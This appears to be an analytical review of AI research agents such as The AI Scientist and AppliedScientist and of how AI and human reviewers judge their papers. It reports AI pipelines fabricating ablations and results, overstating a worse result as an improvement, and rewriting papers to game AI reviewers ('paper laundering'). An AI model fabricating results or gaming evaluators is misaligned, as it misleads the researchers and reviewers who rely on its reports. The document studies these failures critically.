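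In the main experiment, the conference's human reviews guided the first round and the AI reviewer guided the other four. The agent also received the overall score of its previous version. The AI reviewer therefore both supplied most of the criticisms the agent worked on and measured whether the revisions succeeded.

The team tested its reviewer on 650 ICLR papers. The reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.571 with the average human rating, which is the higher value in the best-of-n calculations. That is good for an AI reviewer, but the test covered ordinary conference submissions, not papers an agent had revised in response to the reviewer. As a check, the team scored the revised papers with a held-out AI reviewer, Stanford Reviewer, whose scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings.

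| Reviewer | Original papers | Best version of each paper | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the loop | 5.37 | 6.53 | +1.16 |
| Stanford Reviewer, held out | 5.50 | 6.15 | +0.65 |

The held-out reviewer's scores rose a little over half as much as the in-loop reviewer's. The number of papers scoring at least a 6 rose from 12 to all 30 with the in-loop reviewer, and from 3 to 19 with Stanford Reviewer. *AppliedScientist* treats the agreement between reviewers as a sign that the agent really improved the papers and didn't just fit them to one reviewer.

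The scores support a weaker claim because two AI reviewers can share the same biases, and the evaluation includes no human ratings of the revised papers. Stanford Reviewer is still a better check than the reviewer used in the revision loop. The gain may be smaller on Stanford Reviewer's scale because the agent partly adapted the papers to the other reviewer's preferences. Differences in how the two reviewers use the scale could also explain some of the difference in gains.

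Another problem is that both gains compare the original with each paper's highest-scoring version, not its last. Picking the highest of five noisy scores produces a gain even if the paper never improves. If repeated reviews of an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of five scores would average 1.16 points above the paper's true average, which equals the gain measured with the reviewer in the loop. That much variation is within the range that other studies found for repeated AI reviews of the same paper.

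The published scores for ten randomly chosen papers make it possible to see the effect of picking the best version:

| | V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Best of V1–V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, reviewer in the loop | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The gain is 1.3 points at the best version but only 0.5 at the last. One paper started at 7 and then scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Each version builds on the previous one, so swings that large probably reflect noise in the reviewer at least as much as changes in the paper. The later rounds average higher than the original, which suggests some improvement on this reviewer's scale, but ten papers are too few to say how much. Stanford Reviewer raised its score for seven of the ten, lowered it for two and left one unchanged.

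*AppliedScientist* also includes a control in which the agent had the same tools but, instead of the reviewer's comments, received the same general instruction in every round to criticise its own work. Scores rose much less for the control's papers. This is good evidence that the reviewer's comments changed what the agent did, but weaker evidence that they made the papers better, because only the reviewer that wrote the comments scored the control. Even with no memory of earlier rounds, a model may raise similar points each time and so give higher scores to papers that have already addressed them.

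The agent resolved 128 of 150 problems with execution (85%), such as missing baselines, weak evidence and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 problems with the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. Those problems with the idea were hard to fix because the agent had to keep the paper's central idea unchanged.

The agent had five rounds to find wording that would make the reviewer drop its objections about novelty, and it mostly failed, which is one of the better signs in the study. Of the 17 objections to the papers' ideas that remained after the last round, 14 cited specific earlier work. The team checked all 23 cited papers and found that they existed and supported the objections.

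To see how many papers revision could help, the team had a model classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. By the model's estimate, 48% were rejected only for problems of execution, the kind the agent usually fixed. Another 35% were rejected only for problems with the idea, and the rest for both. Five rounds of revision took around nine hours on one graphics processor and cost about $65 per paper.

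### Changing only the text

A reviewer's score can also rise without any new experiments. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source text and an AI review of the paper, then had the model rewrite the paper once, with no human checking the result. They call this "paper laundering", and it cost about $0.25 per paper.

The team used the same 60 ICLR 2026 submissions as in its comparison of AI and human scores. It combined four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewer models into 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale across all conditions, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every one. Each reviewer model raised its scores more often than it lowered them.

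That average doesn't measure ordinary polishing alone, because one of the four prompts was an open request to manipulate the reviewer. Both rewriting models also came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which may reflect a preference for text from their own model family.

A half-point increase after a rewrite may be justified if the rewrite made the paper easier to follow. Human reviewers also mark papers down for poor presentation.

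Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability and grammar, but say that these rewrites served the AI reviewer's preferences rather than the paper's substance, and that no author checked them. They found that the changes in wording were mostly stylistic, with more hedging and more emphasis. Most of the edits that went beyond style added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The team also argues that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike, even if each one became clearer. The average similarity between the openings of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

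The strongest point in this reply is that the papers contained unsupported interpretations, because a paper gets worse when it claims more than its results show, even if it reads well. The word counts are less convincing, since added hedging can make a claim more accurate and a change of style can be an improvement. The argument about similarity is about the effect on the research literature, and it doesn't show whether a particular paper deserved its higher score.

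In *AppliedScientist*, the held-out reviewer's score rose by 0.65 points at the best of five versions, after hours of experiments. In another study, a single rewrite of the text raised the score by 0.45 points for less than a hundredth of the cost. The two studies used different papers and reviewers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the second result shows that a gain of about half a point doesn't require better research. *AppliedScientist* didn't test an agent that could rewrite the paper but not run experiments. Having people, or at least the held-out reviewer, score that agent's papers would show how much of the gain came from the new experiments.

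## What happened when AI-written papers went to human reviewers?

Developers can also submit AI-written papers to a real venue, where reviewers judge them alongside human work without knowing which papers AI wrote. In 2025, one paper by The AI Scientist scored well enough for acceptance at a workshop, though the workshop accepted most submissions and people had picked the paper from dozens of drafts. In 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two of their own unpublished papers. The researchers rejected both of the papers the agents wrote.

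### Three papers among 43

In early 2025, Sakana AI and its university partners submitted papers by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop on the practical limits of deep learning. They had permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. Because the reviewers were human participants in the experiment, they also had approval from a research ethics board at the University of British Columbia. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The team did not submit to any other venue.

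In the ICLR workshop's *reviewer guidelines* (2025), the organisers told reviewers that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that any one reviewer was unlikely to get one. Reviewers who objected had until 11 February to ask for different papers. This option may have left the remaining reviewers slightly more open to machine-written work than usual, but the warning could also have made them suspicious of any odd phrasing.

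One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team then withdrew all three, as it had agreed to do regardless of the outcome, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones.

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It tests whether a neural network gets better at this when training penalises large changes in its internal representation from one step of the input to the next. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the penalty didn't help and sometimes made things worse.

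The reviewers liked the clear account of an idea that failed, but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks beyond synthetic arithmetic. Some of the experiments they asked for were in the pipeline's original plan but did not appear in the paper. That plan had included standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, machine translation and a comparison with rival methods.

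The workshop suited a paper like this because it welcomes negative results. At most venues, a paper needs a method that beats earlier ones, but here it didn't. Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing that science needs more places to publish negative results. That is a good reason to hold such a workshop, but the theme still removed a common obstacle to acceptance. The pipeline's writing prompts also included guidance specific to this workshop.

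The organisers did not write a meta-review because the team was going to withdraw the paper, and Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. The company uses "passing peer review" to mean that the paper's average score was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The missing decision probably makes little difference, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, this paper ranked well within that share, and Yamada and colleagues report that the organisers would "in all likelihood" have accepted it.

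At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions would average about two acceptances, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. One of the three AI-written papers was accepted, which is below average for this workshop, though three typical papers would do that badly or worse about 22% of the time.

Sakana AI's team judged none of the papers it had submitted good enough for ICLR's main conference, but its two published assessments of them for the workshop differed. In its announcement, the team said the papers "may qualify" for the workshop track. In the later technical report, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) said they had found only one good enough, the same one the reviewers had favoured. This agreement is weak evidence that the team could predict the reviewers' verdict, because the team published both assessments after the scores were in.

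### Thirty-seven drafts for three submissions

People chose the submissions, not the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues report how many ideas, experiments and drafts they chose from:

| Submission | Ideas | Experiments | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional generalisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Effects of mislabelled training data | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
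| Detecting crop pests in images | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The 2025 technical report had described two pools of around twenty ideas each. The later count put the pool for the pest paper at almost seven times that size, so people had far more ideas to choose from than first reported.

People made the selection in three steps. They first looked for ideas that fitted the workshop's call for papers and seemed feasible for current models. They then dropped experiments if the code had errors, the design didn't test the hypothesis, or the early stages produced no working result. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and the wrong length. For the pest paper, they also picked candidate datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, and changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture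 and finance.

The Automated Reviewer couldn't have made the same choice, because the second step required reading the code, which it doesn't receive. All three papers had passed a human check of their experiments before the workshop's reviewers read them, though errors remained.

It is less clear how much the team selected for quality. The criteria in *Nature* cover relevance, working code and formatting, but not quality, which the earlier accounts do mention. Sakana AI said it had submitted what it thought were the top three papers, considering both quality and diversity. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues wrote that they had picked the best manuscript for each idea after inspecting its coherence and scientific quality, and compared themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

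If they did select for quality, the successful paper had an advantage, because it was chosen from 24 drafts and the others from seven and six. In the bell-curve model of best-of-n selection, picking the best of 24 improves expected quality about one and a half times as much as picking the best of six or seven, if the selector is equally accurate each time. With only three papers, though, the idea or luck could also explain the result.

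Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering affected only the cost, because without it the pipeline would still have produced the same three papers word for word, along with many others. This is a good answer to the objection that people improved the papers, but it doesn't show how often the pipeline writes a paper that could pass. Yamada and colleagues state in the technical report that the experiment wasn't designed to measure this, only to see whether the system could produce "at least one paper" that survived peer review.

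The results provide almost no information about the success rate. No workshop reviewer read the other 34 drafts, so the rate across all 37 could be anywhere from 3% (1 in 37), if all the others would have failed, to 95% (35 in 37), if they all would have passed. Even for papers picked by the same people in the same way, one success in three is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%.

Submitting everything would also have shifted much of the work to the reviewers. Adding the 37 drafts to the workshop's 40 human submissions would have nearly doubled the total. At three reviews each, the drafts would have needed 111 reviews instead of nine, and without the filter on ideas there would have been many more drafts.

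*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* objects more broadly to peer review as a test of AI systems, because a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. The AI Scientist's team mostly avoided this problem by using one venue, disclosing both failures and publishing the number of drafts it generated.

Because reviewers' decisions vary randomly, it is a serious problem when developers don't disclose their rejected papers. At NeurIPS 2021, committees accepted 17% of the papers that another committee rejected. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted. The chance would be lower for very weak papers.

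### Would the Automated Reviewer have picked the same paper?

The Automated Reviewer rated one of the three papers above the bar only after the team recalibrated its prompt for a workshop. The workshop's reviewers had favoured the same paper.

Yamada and colleagues don't say whether they recalibrated the prompt before or after they knew the human scores, but the dates suggest it was after. The reviewer they describe runs on o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. Sakana AI had already published the scores in its technical report on 7 April. Unless the team used an earlier version of the reviewer for this test, it already knew which paper was supposed to pass before it changed the prompt.

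This makes the match weak evidence that the reviewer can identify papers good enough for a workshop. A prompt that lowers the acceptance threshold can be adjusted until exactly one of three papers passes, and a reviewer that ranked them at random would put the right one first a third of the time. Scoring all 37 drafts with the reviewer before people made their selection would have been a better test. It would have shown whether the reviewer gave its highest scores to the drafts people chose, and whether it could have made the selection instead of them.

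### Carl and Zochi

The companies Autoscience and Intology also sent work by their AI systems (Carl and Zochi, respectively) to human reviewers at around the same time. Much of the available comparison of the systems comes from Sakana AI and its partners, who had an interest in showing that their own system was more autonomous.

Carl's papers went to the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025, which has lower requirements than a standard workshop. According to Sakana AI, Autoscience acknowledged that people had written the related work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway. The AI Scientist's paper scored high enough for acceptance but was not officially accepted.

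Yamada and colleagues say that Zochi's process was presented as "human-AI collaboration", in which people steered the experiments and made the final figures. Intology later reported that a Zochi paper had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The main proceedings are much harder to get into than a workshop or the Tiny Papers track.

It is less certain how much people contributed to the ACL paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* says in its text that human involvement was limited to preparing the manuscript, but its table of earlier work also lists internal review and the rebuttal. Helping with a rebuttal is more than editing, because it can require deciding which objections are right and what evidence would settle them, and a good rebuttal can raise the scores.

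The AI Scientist had no such help because the workshop had no rebuttal stage. Yamada and colleagues also point out that a rebuttal stage would have meant undisclosed exchanges between the AI system and human reviewers.

Zochi therefore has the strongest acceptance of the three systems, but the evidence that a system wrote its paper alone is strongest for The AI Scientist. None of these papers was accepted at a main conference without people editing or defending it.

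### Who pays for the test?

These experiments depend on volunteer reviewers who already have too much to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* says that growth in submissions has made it harder to match papers with qualified reviewers, and predicts that AI-generated submissions will make this worse. Yamada and colleagues also warn in *Nature* that systems like theirs could overwhelm peer review.

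Sakana AI replies that researchers need to study the quality of AI-generated work, and that submitting a small sample with permission is one of the best ways to do it. The team asked first, submitted only three papers and let reviewers opt out. If every submission got three reviews, its papers received nine of the workshop's roughly 129 reviews. Withdrawing the papers kept them out of the published record, but it also meant that reviewers had spent time on work that was never going to appear.

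This is a reasonable defence of a small experiment, but one that small can't measure how often a system succeeds. To estimate a success rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, a team would need to submit about 96 papers. At three reviews each, that is 288 reviews, more than twice as many as the whole workshop needed.

Checking AI-written papers before submission also takes time. In the abstract of their talk at the workshop, Yamada and colleagues listed the time needed to verify AI outputs as one of the remaining challenges. If developers skip this checking, they leave it to the reviewers.

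ICLR 2026 received AI-generated papers and reviews without any such arrangement, which added to the work of the people running the conference. ICLR announced that area chairs would identify problematic papers and reviewers over the following one to two weeks. It planned to use detection software to help find poor AI-generated reviews, and it asked authors who had received them to send evidence, such as invented references. It also promised a public update on the papers it rejected without full review.

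Suspected AI-written submissions can show how much AI-written work reaches a conference, but they are a poor test of what an AI system can do alone. Detection software can flag text that a model probably wrote, but neither it nor a high score from reviewers can establish who had the idea, who checked the experiments or how many earlier drafts failed.

### Experts grade their own research questions

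*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tests AI systems through a "shadow evaluation" instead of using conference reviewers. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

The team ran two of these evaluations with papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit, and full web access.

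| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. The agents then tested these ideas on small synthetic or hand-assembled datasets and presented negative results as findings, although the experiments were too weak to support them. The reviewers objected that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

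The agents also gave up too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model credit unspent, even though neither paper met the agents' own standard for success. Both papers also broke technical submission requirements, despite explicit instructions on length.

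The paper that did well at the ICLR workshop was also a negative result on synthetic data. The newer model probably did worse than the older one more because the tests differed than because the models did. The workshop welcomed failed ideas, and its reviewers judged a paper that people had picked from 24 drafts. The shadow evaluations held one run per question to the standard of a top conference, and their graders knew the subject unusually well. The AI Scientist's team had also rejected its own papers by that standard.

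The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The scores don't show how harshly they would have graded another research group's attempt. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. The team argues that the papers were too weak for bias to explain the rejections, and it has released the reviews and some of the other material so that outside experts can judge for themselves.

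The team repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. The result was similar, with nearly all the same failures. The team plans to test more papers and newer models.

AI reviewers had raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The team had instructed the agents to get feedback from a second AI agent and from outside reviewing tools as they worked. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to the feedback by adding caveats to their existing results and continuing with the same experiments.

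## Which errors did the reviewers let through?

In the paper that scored 6.33 at the ICLR workshop, the test set repeated questions from the training set. Neither of the paper's two published reviews mentions this serious flaw. The AI Scientist's team found it by reading the code. They also reviewed the paper as if for ICLR's main conference, commented on it line by line and reran one of its experiments.

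### Familiar questions in the test set

In the paper's experiments on compositional generalisation, a neural network reads short arithmetic expressions such as 3+5 and predicts the answer. The test set has to contain expressions that were not in the training set, because the experiments test whether the network can handle new combinations. The pipeline's code drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never removed the expressions that appeared in both.

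Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times to measure how much the test set overlapped with the training set. They used the numbers 1 to 9 with addition and multiplication, and had 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples. They report that about 57% of the test set overlapped, on average.

The real overlap between the training and test sets was probably close to 100%. Nine first numbers, nine second numbers and two operators give only 162 different expressions. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss a given expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so roughly 99.8% of the test questions should also appear in the training set. The 57% figure probably comes from counting repeated expressions only once. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5%. Even with all four arithmetic operators, which give 324 expressions,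 the overlap would be about 95%.

Testing on familiar questions undermines the paper's main result, that an extra penalty during training doesn't help the network generalise. Such a test mostly measures how well the network fitted its training data, so it would not have detected whether the penalty helped or harmed performance on new combinations. The workshop's reviewers had praised the paper for showing clearly that the penalty didn't work.

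### A penalty on the wrong part of the network

The network is an LSTM, which reads one character at a time and carries a memory, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The paper's notation suggests that the penalty discourages large changes in this memory, but the code applies it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each character before the network takes neighbouring characters into account.

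For the expression 3+5, the penalty pulls the numbers that represent "3" towards those for the plus sign, and the numbers for the plus sign towards those for "5". This makes the characters harder to tell apart, which may be why the penalty sometimes lowered accuracy. The lower accuracy is therefore little evidence for or against the paper's idea, which was to keep the network's memory stable.

One published review repeats the mistake. The reviewer, who reported a confidence of 4 out of 5, described the method as "squeezing" the hidden state and found the idea interesting. The reviewer also considered it an important insight that more complex operators are a bottleneck for the network. The paper describes that experiment as varying the number of operators in an expression, but in the code that Yamada and colleagues reprint, every expression has exactly one operator, and greater complexity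 only lengthens the list of operators to choose from. Accuracy may have fallen simply because multiplication gives a wider range of answers than addition, and the code counts an answer as correct only if it is within 0.5 of the true value.

The reviewer could hardly have known any of this. Peer reviewers normally assume that the methods section describes the code that produced the results.

### Errors that readers could have seen

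Other errors were visible in the paper. In an experiment reported in the appendix, the pipeline gave the LSTM attention, which lets a network look back at any part of its input. According to the text, this made little difference to accuracy, but the figure shows 100% accuracy with attention and about 85% without it.

Neither published review mentions the contradiction. One reviewer objected that the paper tested only the LSTM, and suggested trying transformers because they use attention. The appendix covered both attention and a simpler recurrent network, so this reviewer may not have read it. When the team reran the comparison with the numbers 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without it. They concluded that the original task was too easy.

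The table compares the main problems with what the reviewers raised. The last column is based on the Automated Reviewer's inputs, which exclude the figures and the code.

| Problem | Raised by workshop reviewers | Visible in the paper | Visible to the Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear reason why the penalty should help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only synthetic tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
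| Attention result contradicts its figure | No | Yes | No |
| Captions that don't match their figures | No | Yes | No |
| A 2016 textbook credited with the LSTM, which dates from 1997 | No | Yes, to readers who know the field | Yes, from its training |
| Test questions repeated from training | No | Only with the number range, operators and sample sizes | Same |
| Penalty applied to the embeddings | No | No | No |
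| Wrong values for dropout and penalty strength | No | No | No |

The entries for the workshop reviewers are based on the two published reviews and the team's summary of all three. The third review is unpublished because the reviewer did not reply when the team asked for permission, and it may contain points the summary leaves out.

Yamada and colleagues report only the Automated Reviewer's verdict on this paper, so we don't know which problems it found. It could not have detected the contradiction in the attention experiment, because the 100% appears only in the figure.

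Finding an error doesn't always lead to rejection. The team knew about the overlap and still rated the paper's soundness as "good". They gave it a 5 (borderline accept) as a workshop paper and a 4 as a conference paper. They might have rated it lower if they had estimated the overlap at close to 100%.

### Errors that got past the team's own checks

The team checked the drafts for broken citations and duplicated figures but missed some of both. The paper on mislabelled training data still had question marks in place of three citations, and it showed the same results in both the main text and the appendix. The pipeline's vision-language model had also checked for duplicate figures. In one case, the copies had different scales on the vertical axis, which may be why the model missed them.

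The same paper has a more serious problem. It concludes that standard remedies for mislabelled data do little to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The figure it cites as evidence compares the accuracy of two networks and includes none of the remedies. The text also gives an accuracy of 85% where the figure shows 75%, and a calibration error of 0.35 where the figure shows 0.23 or 0.24. It describes 100 passes through the training data, but the experiments used 20 or 30.

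Many of the errors in this lower-scoring paper were visible to anyone who compared the text with the figures, unlike the overlap in the successful paper.

### A worse result reported as an improvement

The template-based version wrote "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" about the idea that the pipeline had rated 9 for interestingness. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data, which here are points that form simple shapes. The pipeline split the model's network into a "global" branch for the overall shape and a "local" branch for details, and had the network learn how much weight to give each branch.

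The paper reports the KL divergence, an estimate of how much the generated points differ from the real ones, so lower is better:

| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, fixed weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Learned weights, run to study the weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
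| Final version | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

Yamada and colleagues checked the main numbers against the logs and found an exact match. The errors are in the interpretation. On the moons dataset, the final version did slightly worse than the original network, but the paper calls the change from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement". The conclusion also reports reductions on all the datasets.

The largest claimed gain is a 12.8% reduction on the dinosaur. The paper's main contribution is learned weights, but the version with fixed weights did even better on that shape. The gain may also be noise. The fourth row appears to be the same model as the third, run again to record its weights, yet their dinosaur results differ by 0.163, which is more than the final version's gain of 0.127 over the original network. On the circle, the two runs also differ by more than the claimed gain.

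A careful reader could find these problems in the paper's table, but the AI review printed with the paper mentions none of them. Yamada and colleagues noticed the false improvement on the moons dataset but still listed the empirical results among the paper's strengths, partly because the generated shapes looked better. So the experts, too, may have accepted a gain that the data don't clearly support.

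The AI reviewer gives the paper a 5 and recommends rejection. It objects to the lack of theory, the amount of computation, the simple datasets and the small number of ablations. These are reasonable points, but the paper already acknowledges the heavy computation, and the template allowed only these datasets. The reviewer also asks for a clearer explanation of the "autoencoder aggregator", although the method doesn't have one. The phrase may come from the sample review in the 2024 reviewer's prompt. The score suggests that the older reviewer wrote this review, because the 2026 reviewer gave no diffusion paper more than a 4.

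The method also has a problem that is harder to see. The local branch is supposed to work on an enlarged version of each point's two coordinates, but according to Yamada and colleagues, the code passes on only the first two dimensions, so the branch still gets two numbers per point. Even the full enlarged version would add no information, because it is a linear transformation of the same two coordinates. They suspect that the network works more like a mixture of experts, in which different parts specialise in different inputs, and that the paper's explanation in terms of global and local features may be wrong.

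They conclude that identifying the paper's real shortcomings takes some knowledge of the field and that the Automated Reviewer only partly caught them. They also say it asked how the enlargement affects the local branch, which would have come close to the error. The printed review contains no such question, so the question may come from another run of the reviewer.

The paper also contains smaller errors. It lists the hardware as NVIDIA V100 chips, although the experiments ran on H100s. The pipeline had no information about the hardware and made up a plausible answer. It also guessed the software version. The bibliography has only nine entries, and one work appears twice.

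### Language models that could see the answer

Yamada and colleagues say a common failure in the template-based language modelling runs was that upcoming text leaked into the input. This made the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, deceptively good.

Language models like these normally block access to everything after the current position. A new component can accidentally restore that access if it summarises a whole passage and uses the summary to adjust predictions at the start of the passage.

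StyleFusion, the language modelling paper that the 2024 reviewer gave a 5, may have this problem. Its network estimates the style of a passage and uses the estimate to adjust the processing at every position. The equations seem to base this estimate on the whole passage, so the adjustment at the beginning could carry information about the end. Checking the code would show whether it does. Any leak might have had little effect, because there are only four styles.

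A leak doesn't guarantee a good review. The 2026 reviewer gave none of the 72 language modelling papers more than a 3, even though leaks were common in this template. There is no sign that it detected the leaks. It may have marked the papers down for other reasons, or the leaked results may not have been strong enough to raise the scores.

### Ideas that belonged to someone else

Some AI-written work is sound but unoriginal. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel AI-written ideas seemed.

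Experts judged that 12 of the 50 AI-written proposals (24%) either paraphrased existing work, matching its methods one to one, or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledging the source. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 13% and 38%. Experts who search for copying would probably also find some in human-written proposals, so AI may not account for the whole figure.

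The documents got past the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them. In separate controlled experiments, Gupta and Pruthi found automated detectors inadequate even when a language model had deliberately copied ideas. Copied ideas are hard to detect by comparing wording, because two descriptions of the same method can share few phrases. The AI Scientist's novelty check compares ideas instead, but it is given only abstracts, which may leave out a method's details.

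A close resemblance doesn't prove copying. Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist proposed an idea about grokking, and that a human team later published a journal paper with a very similar core idea, which the team carried out better.

### Experiments that never happened

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript has even less evidence to work with when the experiments are invented. Like Jr. AI Scientist, early versions of The AI Scientist made up ablations when they lacked the data, in their case whole tables. Explicit instructions reduced this, but the system still sometimes invented both results and minor details.

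In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the panel that accepted many fabricated papers consisted of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, with acceptance thresholds calibrated on ICLR 2025 data. The Automated Reviewer also runs on o4-mini, so it may accept fabricated papers too, although its decisions don't use the same thresholds.

The study used a fourth model, GPT-5, to check the papers for integrity concerns. Separating this check from the scores makes sense, because quality scores are normally based on the assumption that the experiments took place. Consistent results and thorough comparisons are good reasons to accept a paper if its experiments were run, but they only make a fabricated paper more convincing.

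### What would have exposed each error

| Needed to find the error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Text, tables and figures | The false improvement on the moons; the attention result; the untested remedies for mislabelled data |
| Existing literature | The wrong source for the LSTM; borrowed ideas |
| Code and logs | Repeated test questions; the penalty on the embeddings; leaked text; invented ablations; wrong hardware |
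| A new run | The perfect score on an easy task; denoising gains that may be noise |

More careful reading would help only with the first group. To find the errors in the code, reviewers would have to examine materials that they usually don't get or don't have time for.

Rerunning an experiment often doesn't reveal a flaw in its code, because the flaw affects every run. The AI Scientist repeated its selected experiments with different random seeds, which Sakana AI says was meant to improve accuracy, reproducibility and statistical rigour. But a different seed only draws another test set from the same pool of expressions, so it would overlap with the training set just as much. The team's own rerun was informative because they changed the range of numbers.

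Most of this evidence comes from the system's developers, who chose which papers to analyse in depth. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside evaluation, calls the results "mixed" in its title. It defines "artificial research intelligence" as the ability to do research that is indistinguishable from human research. The workshop paper may have come close to meeting that definition for readers who had only the PDF. But the workshop's 40 human-written papers didn't get the same scrutiny, and some of them may also have had errors in their code.

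### Missed or rewarded?

Some errors survive only because nobody notices them, and these should be about as common in the selected papers as in the discarded ones. The wrong hardware in the denoising paper is probably an example, since naming a different chip gives a paper no obvious advantage. Other errors make a result or a paper look better, so a pipeline that selects for high scores also selects for these errors. They become more common among the selected papers as the pipeline chooses from more candidates.

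Leaked text is probably an error of the second kind, because it improves the performance figures that the tree-search judge compares. But the reported leaks come from the template-based version, which has no tree search, so they aren't evidence that the judge favoured leaks.

The repeated test questions are harder to classify. A version of the code without duplicates would probably have had lower accuracy, so the tree search might have abandoned it. But if the first working program already contained the flaw, every later attempt may have inherited it, leaving no better version to choose. The overlap may also have contributed to the negative result, which suited the workshop's theme, because testing on familiar questions can hide differences in generalisation.

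Jr. AI Scientist provides the clearest evidence of reviewers rewarding an error, because its developers saw review scores rise after the writing agent invented ablations. The study by Jiang and colleagues shows that reviewers can accept fabricated papers even when nobody has tuned them to the reviewers' scores. It doesn't show how much more often fabricated papers would be accepted if a pipeline also selected for high scores.

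Researchers would have to compare how often each kind of error occurs in selected and discarded papers to separate the two. The detailed analyses by Yamada and colleagues cover papers that people had already picked. If a flaw occurred in 20% of discarded papers and 40% of selected ones, a study would need about 80 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the whole workshop experiment produced only 37 drafts. Someone would also have to read the code for all 160 papers.

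## What would help a reviewer catch more of these errors?

Reading the code behind 160 papers would take a person weeks. A language model can make a first pass much faster, but only if it has the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an automated auditor did about as well as a coin toss when it had only the paper. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs, which record what the pipeline did at each step.

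### Four failures in two pipelines

Luo and colleagues first tested how often pipelines make mistakes that may not be visible in the finished paper. They ran Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist on a task they had invented, so that no model could have seen it in training. The task was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes follows a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles.

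The first failure is a poor choice of benchmark, such as testing a method only on easy datasets. The team gave each system a list of 20 datasets under random names and asked it to choose four. When The AI Scientist could see the best earlier result on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty and usually took datasets from the top of the list.

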